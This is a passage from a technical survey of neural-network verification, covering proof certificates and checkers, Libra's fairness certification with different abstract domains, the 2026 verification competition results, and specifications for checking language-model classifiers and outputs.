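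Because each ReLU can be active or inactive, the certificate is a tree of cases. To prove y ≤ 2.5 in the running example, the tree could split on the first neuron and, if that neuron is active, on the second. Every case uses the equation y − a1 − a2 = 0. If the first neuron is active, the case also uses a1 − x1 − x2 = 0, and if the second is active, it uses a2 − x1 + x2 = 0. A counterexample would need y > 2.5.

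| Case | Sum of the chosen equations | Lower limit of the left side |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | y − a1 − a2 = 0 | 2.5 − 0 − 2 = 0.5 |
| First active, second inactive | y − a2 − x1 − x2 = 0 | 2.5 − 0 − 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
| Both active | y − 2·x1 = 0 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 |

In every case the left side would have to be 0 but is above 0.5, so no counterexample exists. All the multipliers are 0 or 1. The last column uses the interval rule for affine layers, so the checker ends each case with a small box computation. The first case also uses the bound a2 ≤ 2, which the certificate has to justify separately as a lemma. The checker verifies the lemmas and multipliers and confirms that the cases cover every possibility.

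Certificates can become very large. Reluplex's proof of φ6 for an ACAS Xu network used 548,496 splits, which would give a tree with 548,497 final cases. With one multiplier per case for each of the network's 305 affine equations, the certificate could contain about 167 million numbers. Marabou also takes time to record the certificate, and the checker has to read it.

In the 2022 tests, some of Marabou's certificates were wrong, probably because of rounding, although its verdicts were right. A failed check is therefore a reason to doubt the proof, but it doesn't show that the specification is false. Marabou also starts recording its certificates only after preprocessing, so an error in preprocessing could go unnoticed.

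The checker that comes with Marabou is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, which brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin and colleagues (2023) rewrote it with exact numbers of any length in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Imandra's proof environment isn't built for running code quickly, so they converted the checker to OCaml, which runs outside that environment and keeps the exact arithmetic.

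*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) proved that the checker's central part, its use of the Farkas lemma, is sound. In tests, the new checker and Marabou's own both accepted every certificate. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the new checker the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, and names support for other solvers as the next step. Research on certificates has since spread beyond Marabou. Ladner and colleagues cite a paper by NeuralSAT's developers on generating and checking proofs, and mention the long-term goal of requiring a certificate for every proof claimed in the competition.

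For bound propagation, one can also check the rules themselves instead of each result. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) proposes a language in which developers write the mathematics of a verifier, such as the lines that bound a ReLU, separately from the code that makes it fast. A program then tries to prove that the rules are sound for networks of any architecture. This would catch the mistake with GELU, but wouldn't by itself catch a bug in the fast code.

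Neither approach removes the difference between the real-valued network and the deployed one. An exact checker could accept a correct certificate for the Order3 network, and the network could still misclassify almost every input if the computer running it adds numbers in the wrong order.

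## What each method proves in measured comparisons

Two verifiers usually differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much of the gap between their results comes from the domain. Libra, a tool that certifies fairness, allows something closer to a controlled experiment, because its user can change the domain and leave the rest of the program as it is. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, ran it with boxes, symbolic propagation and DeepPoly. (Their BOXES option is the ordinary box domain, not the unions of Gurfinkel and Chaki.)

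### One analysis, three domains

Libra uses a two-stage analysis to check that changing a sensitive input such as age, with all other inputs fixed, never changes the class. Unlike local robustness, this has to hold for every possible applicant.

The first stage cuts the input space into boxes and runs the chosen domain on each. It never cuts the sensitive input, because each box has to contain all the ages that Libra compares. If the network can reach only one class on a box, that box is fair. If it can reach several, but at most U neurons are unstable, the box goes to the second stage, where Libra works backwards from each class with sets of polyhedra to find exactly which inputs lead to it. If more than U neurons are unstable, Libra cuts the box again, or sets it aside without a verdict if cutting would make its edges shorter than L.

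The paper's example is a credit network with four hidden neurons and two inputs, the requested amount and the applicant's age, both scaled to [0, 1]. With U = 2 and L = 0.25, Libra first cuts the amount at 0.5. On the lower half, three neurons are always active, so that piece is ready for the second stage. Libra cuts the upper half again at 0.75. The piece below 0.75 has two unstable neurons, which is few enough, but the piece above has too many and is too short to cut again. Libra therefore analyses 75% of the input space. It proves the network fair for amounts up to 0.5 and finds bias for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75.

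A smaller L doesn't always help. Suppose x2 were the sensitive input in the running example. Both neurons would stay unstable however finely Libra cut x1, because x2 would still range over [−1, 1]. Cutting x1 would therefore never succeed with U = 1 and would be unnecessary with U = 2.

The next table shows how much of the input space Libra covered for networks trained on census data with 23 inputs, using L = 0.5 and U = 4 on a 12-core processor.

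| Hidden neurons | Boxes | Symbolic propagation | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.26% in 34 min | 95.14% in 19 min | 93.99% in 30 min |
| 12 | 49.83% in 14 min | 72.29% in 24 min | 60.52% in 11 min |
| 20 | 38.92% in 2 min | 51.01% in 15 min | 49.62% in 3 min |
| 40 | 0.35% in 2 min | 34.62% in 7 min | 26.39% in 10 min |
| 45 | 1.74% in 2 min | 41.98% in 10 min | 36.60% in 3 min |

Libra runs fastest with boxes on the three largest networks only because it leaves most of the pieces unresolved. Raising the limit on unstable neurons from four to ten increased the coverage with boxes on the 40-neuron network to just 0.80%.

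The order changes when Libra has to cover the whole input space. In a test on credit data, Urban and colleagues set L to 0 so that Libra couldn't leave out any piece. They had biased the training data by giving bad ratings to some applicants aged 60 or over who asked for more than 1,000 euros. For requests above that amount, the median running time was 97 minutes with boxes, 42 with symbolic propagation and 16 with DeepPoly. With all three, the median share of the input space that Libra found biased was 23.41%, compared with about 6.7% for networks trained on fair data. The results agree because the second stage is exact, so a looser domain in the first stage adds work without changing the result.

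A single pass is fastest with boxes, but their looser bounds leave more neurons unstable, so Libra has to cut the input space more and analyze more pieces with polyhedra, which are far slower. In a test of a 20-neuron network on the whole census input space, the first stage left 8,700 pieces for the polyhedra when it used boxes, 4,076 with DeepPoly and 3,481 with symbolic propagation. Libra took two and a half hours to cover 94.03% of the space with boxes, and an hour and a half to cover 99.94% with symbolic propagation.

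Tighter bounds do not always save time. On a question about how prior offences influence predicted reoffending, the longest run for networks trained on fair data took 45 hours with boxes, 52 with DeepPoly and 61 with symbolic propagation. Tighter bounds also help little if they settle no additional pieces. On a network with 320 hidden neurons and a region that makes up a twelfth of the input space, boxes covered 83.3% of the region in 31 minutes, and DeepPoly covered the same percentage in 52 minutes. In every piece they settled, the network could reach only one class.

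### The 2026 competition

The annual competition compares whole tools, so it can't isolate the effect of a domain in this way, but it covers far more networks. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 queries. Thirteen tools took part. Each team chose one of three rented machines of equal cost. One had 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and the other two had fewer cores and a GPU. Tools that met the time limit earned no extra points for being faster.

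The organisers add up a tool's points on each benchmark and scale them so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counts as much as one with 1,080, and the highest possible total is 2,400. The table gives results that Ladner and colleagues report for some of the tools.

| Tool | Main methods | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
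| Vibecheck | several domains, branch and bound | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | bounds with a SAT-style search | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | star sets | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | zonotopes, input and neuron splitting | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| SuperSimple | attack and linear bounds, no splitting | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
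| nnenum | star sets and coarser enclosures | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |
| Agate | attack, and boxes with input splitting | 0 | 254 | 0 |

The winner decided 94% of the queries. Three tools decided every ACAS Xu query within the time limit. Some benchmarks in the smaller extended track used the new features of VNN-LIB 2.0. One of these tested whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its specifications.

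According to Kaulen and colleagues, the main track had only seven tools and 16 benchmarks in 2025, so the rankings from the two years are comparable but the totals aren't. α,β-CROWN won again in 2025, against NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth place, partly because penalties for incorrect results cancelled its score on the safeNLP benchmark. Without those penalties, its 963 correct answers there would have earned 89 points, just enough to overtake PyRAT.

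Vibecheck was built in two months with Claude Code. It reached 97% of the winner's score, received no penalties, and equalled or beat α,β-CROWN on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. More than half of its deficit came from one traffic-sign benchmark, where it found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36. Most of its techniques were already known, and one of its developers, Stanley Bak, had previously written nnenum. The result is therefore good evidence that an expert can now build a competitive verifier quickly, but weaker evidence about what someone without that background could do.

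### How far simple methods get

Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a baseline. It first runs a gradient-based attack. If the attack finds no counterexample, it computes bounds with CROWN and then with alpha-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if these are too loose. It never splits the problem into subproblems, and it ran on the machine without a GPU.

SuperSimple settled 46% of the queries. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. A quick attack can therefore settle most of the competition's false specifications, but most of the true ones need more than a single set of linear bounds.

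The second figure depends heavily on which queries people submit. On MalBeWare, a benchmark for malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 specifications and the winner 121. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two image-classification benchmarks, SuperSimple proved none, while the winner proved 127 and 139. Their proposers had filtered these two benchmarks to leave out queries that plain CROWN can prove, so linear bounds would look better on unfiltered queries.

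Agate is the closest thing in the competition to a test of plain boxes, because it obtains its proofs by IBP with input splitting. The next table compares the number of proofs on seven of its benchmarks. (TLL networks have a special lattice structure, and the distribution-shift networks classify distorted digits.)

| Benchmark | Inputs | Agate | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL | 2 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
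| LinearizeNN | 4 | 0 | 14 | 59 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 85 | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 162 | 161 | 418 |
| Distribution shift | 792 | 0 | 53 | 64 |
| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | 0 | 21 | 25 |
| MalBeWare | about 4,000 | 0 | 120 | 121 |

On ACAS Xu, boxes with splitting proved more than linear bounds without splitting. They proved nothing on the benchmarks with hundreds of inputs, as one would expect, because splitting needs too many pieces there. Having few inputs isn't always enough for this method to work, as the results on LinearizeNN show. Its network passes four numbers through an image generator and then a controller that steers an aircraft on a taxiway, and the boxes presumably become too wide as they pass through these stages.

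Even when boxes succeed, they can take much longer than zonotopes. The first 45 ACAS Xu queries are all true. Agate, which splits the input and uses boxes, proved three of them, in 38, 51 and 97 seconds. PyRAT, which also splits the input but uses zonotopes, proved all 45 in under three seconds each.

Agate's total score was 0 because penalties for faulty counterexamples cancelled all the points from its proofs, so the score doesn't measure how well boxes work. On ACAS Xu, Agate would have scored 70 points if its 46 penalised answers had all come with valid counterexamples. A more mature program might also prove more with the same method.

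### What the scores leave out

Many developers adjust their tools' settings for each benchmark, so a score reflects both the tool and its developers' skill in configuring it, and other users may get worse results. NNV's team, for example, picks a different first step depending on the size of the network and the input. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. Kaulen offers SuperSimple partly to indicate what non-experts can achieve.

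The participants also propose many of the benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24. On one of these, about the stability of a small drone's controller, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything. A different set of benchmarks would have given different totals, though the selection is not necessarily unfair, since people tend to propose the problems they work on.

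On another of the seven benchmarks, a set of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries. α,β-CROWN came next with 123, which the scaling turned into only 61.5 points. ACT may be much better at transformers, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. Marabou's 2023 proofs for vision transformers had also appeared to cover every query, and they later turned out to be unsound.

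A verifier's result can also depend on how a network is written. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built a benchmark with Relusplitter, a program that turns stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the function the network computes. Every network in the benchmark was identical or equivalent to one from an earlier benchmark. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still decided all 120 queries, but PyRAT decided 94 and SuperSimple 52.

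Many of the specifications concern very small changes. The vision transformers have to withstand a change of 1/255 per pixel. MetaRoom tests whether a classifier still recognises indoor objects when the camera moves, but the camera typically shifts by at most a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by at most 0.00025 degrees. A proof for such small movements is little evidence of how the classifier would perform on a robot driving through a room. For larger changes, the specification is often false. The traffic-sign benchmark allows changes of 1 to 15 per pixel, and no tool proved any of its 45 specifications, while α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples.

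Verifiers can handle large input sets when the network has few input variables. In the cersyve benchmark, they must decide whether a controller's safety certificate is valid in every state of a bounded space, rather than near one example. The systems have two to six state variables, and three tools decided all 12 queries.

### How large the verified networks are

A network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify, as these selected benchmarks from the competition show. The last column gives the number of queries that α,β-CROWN decided.

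| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| TLL | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGG-16, an image classifier and the largest network in the main track. Some of these specifications allow a change to a single pixel and others to all 150,528. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, but they use attention, which doesn't split into linear cases as ReLU does, and the same tool left 77 of their queries undecided.

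The proposers had already simplified these transformers to make verification possible. The transformers have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. Each 32 × 32-pixel image is divided into only 4 or 16 patches, whereas a language model can attend to thousands of words at once. The 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as these transformers. Developers rarely publish the size of today's leading models.

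Research on larger models has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), by NeuralSAT's developers, which according to its title is a step towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. However, Newcomb's *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (2026), a review of 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025, lists scalability to large and complex models among the field's persistent gaps and language models as a topic for future research. NNV also offers conformal prediction, a statistical method that scales to larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

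### Can anyone write the specification?

A verifier fast enough for a large language model would still need a specification, but that specification could be useful without defining good behaviour in full. The safeNLP proposal covers two narrow problems: recognising when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human, and handling medical questions safely. It notes that European law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and argues that developers should formally guarantee this disclosure if possible.

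Their specifications come from real sentences. For each sentence, they generate variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words, and by having a language model rephrase it. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into a vector. They then take the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains these vectors and require a small classifier to give the same answer throughout the box. They suggest using such verified classifiers to screen messages before a larger model sees them. Verifiers can already handle the resulting queries. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 418 of them and refuted 662.

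These proofs cover only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not Sentence-BERT or the model that writes the reply. The boxes also capture meaning imperfectly. A box may contain vectors that no sentence produces, so a counterexample may not correspond to anything a user could type. Paraphrases that nobody generated may also lie outside the box, and the proof doesn't apply to those. The first problem is much smaller for boxes of pixel values, because every point in them is an image, up to rounding.

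Specifications can also cover the text that a model produces. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses PCTL, a logic for statements about probabilities. Such a logic could be used to require, for example, that the probability of an insult within the first 50 words is at most 1%. The logic gives "probability" and "within" precise meanings, but whoever writes the requirement must still define what counts as an insult.

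This is the main objection to formal specifications for large models. Albarghouthi's point about photographs of cats applies even more strongly to words like "harmful" and "honest". One remedy is to train a second network to recognise harmful text and prove that it never classifies the first network's output as harmful. The image generators in the competition are already checked this way. The generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the specification requires the estimate to be close to the request. A proof guarantees that the two networks agree, but if both make the same mistake, the specification can hold even when the vehicle is at the wrong distance.
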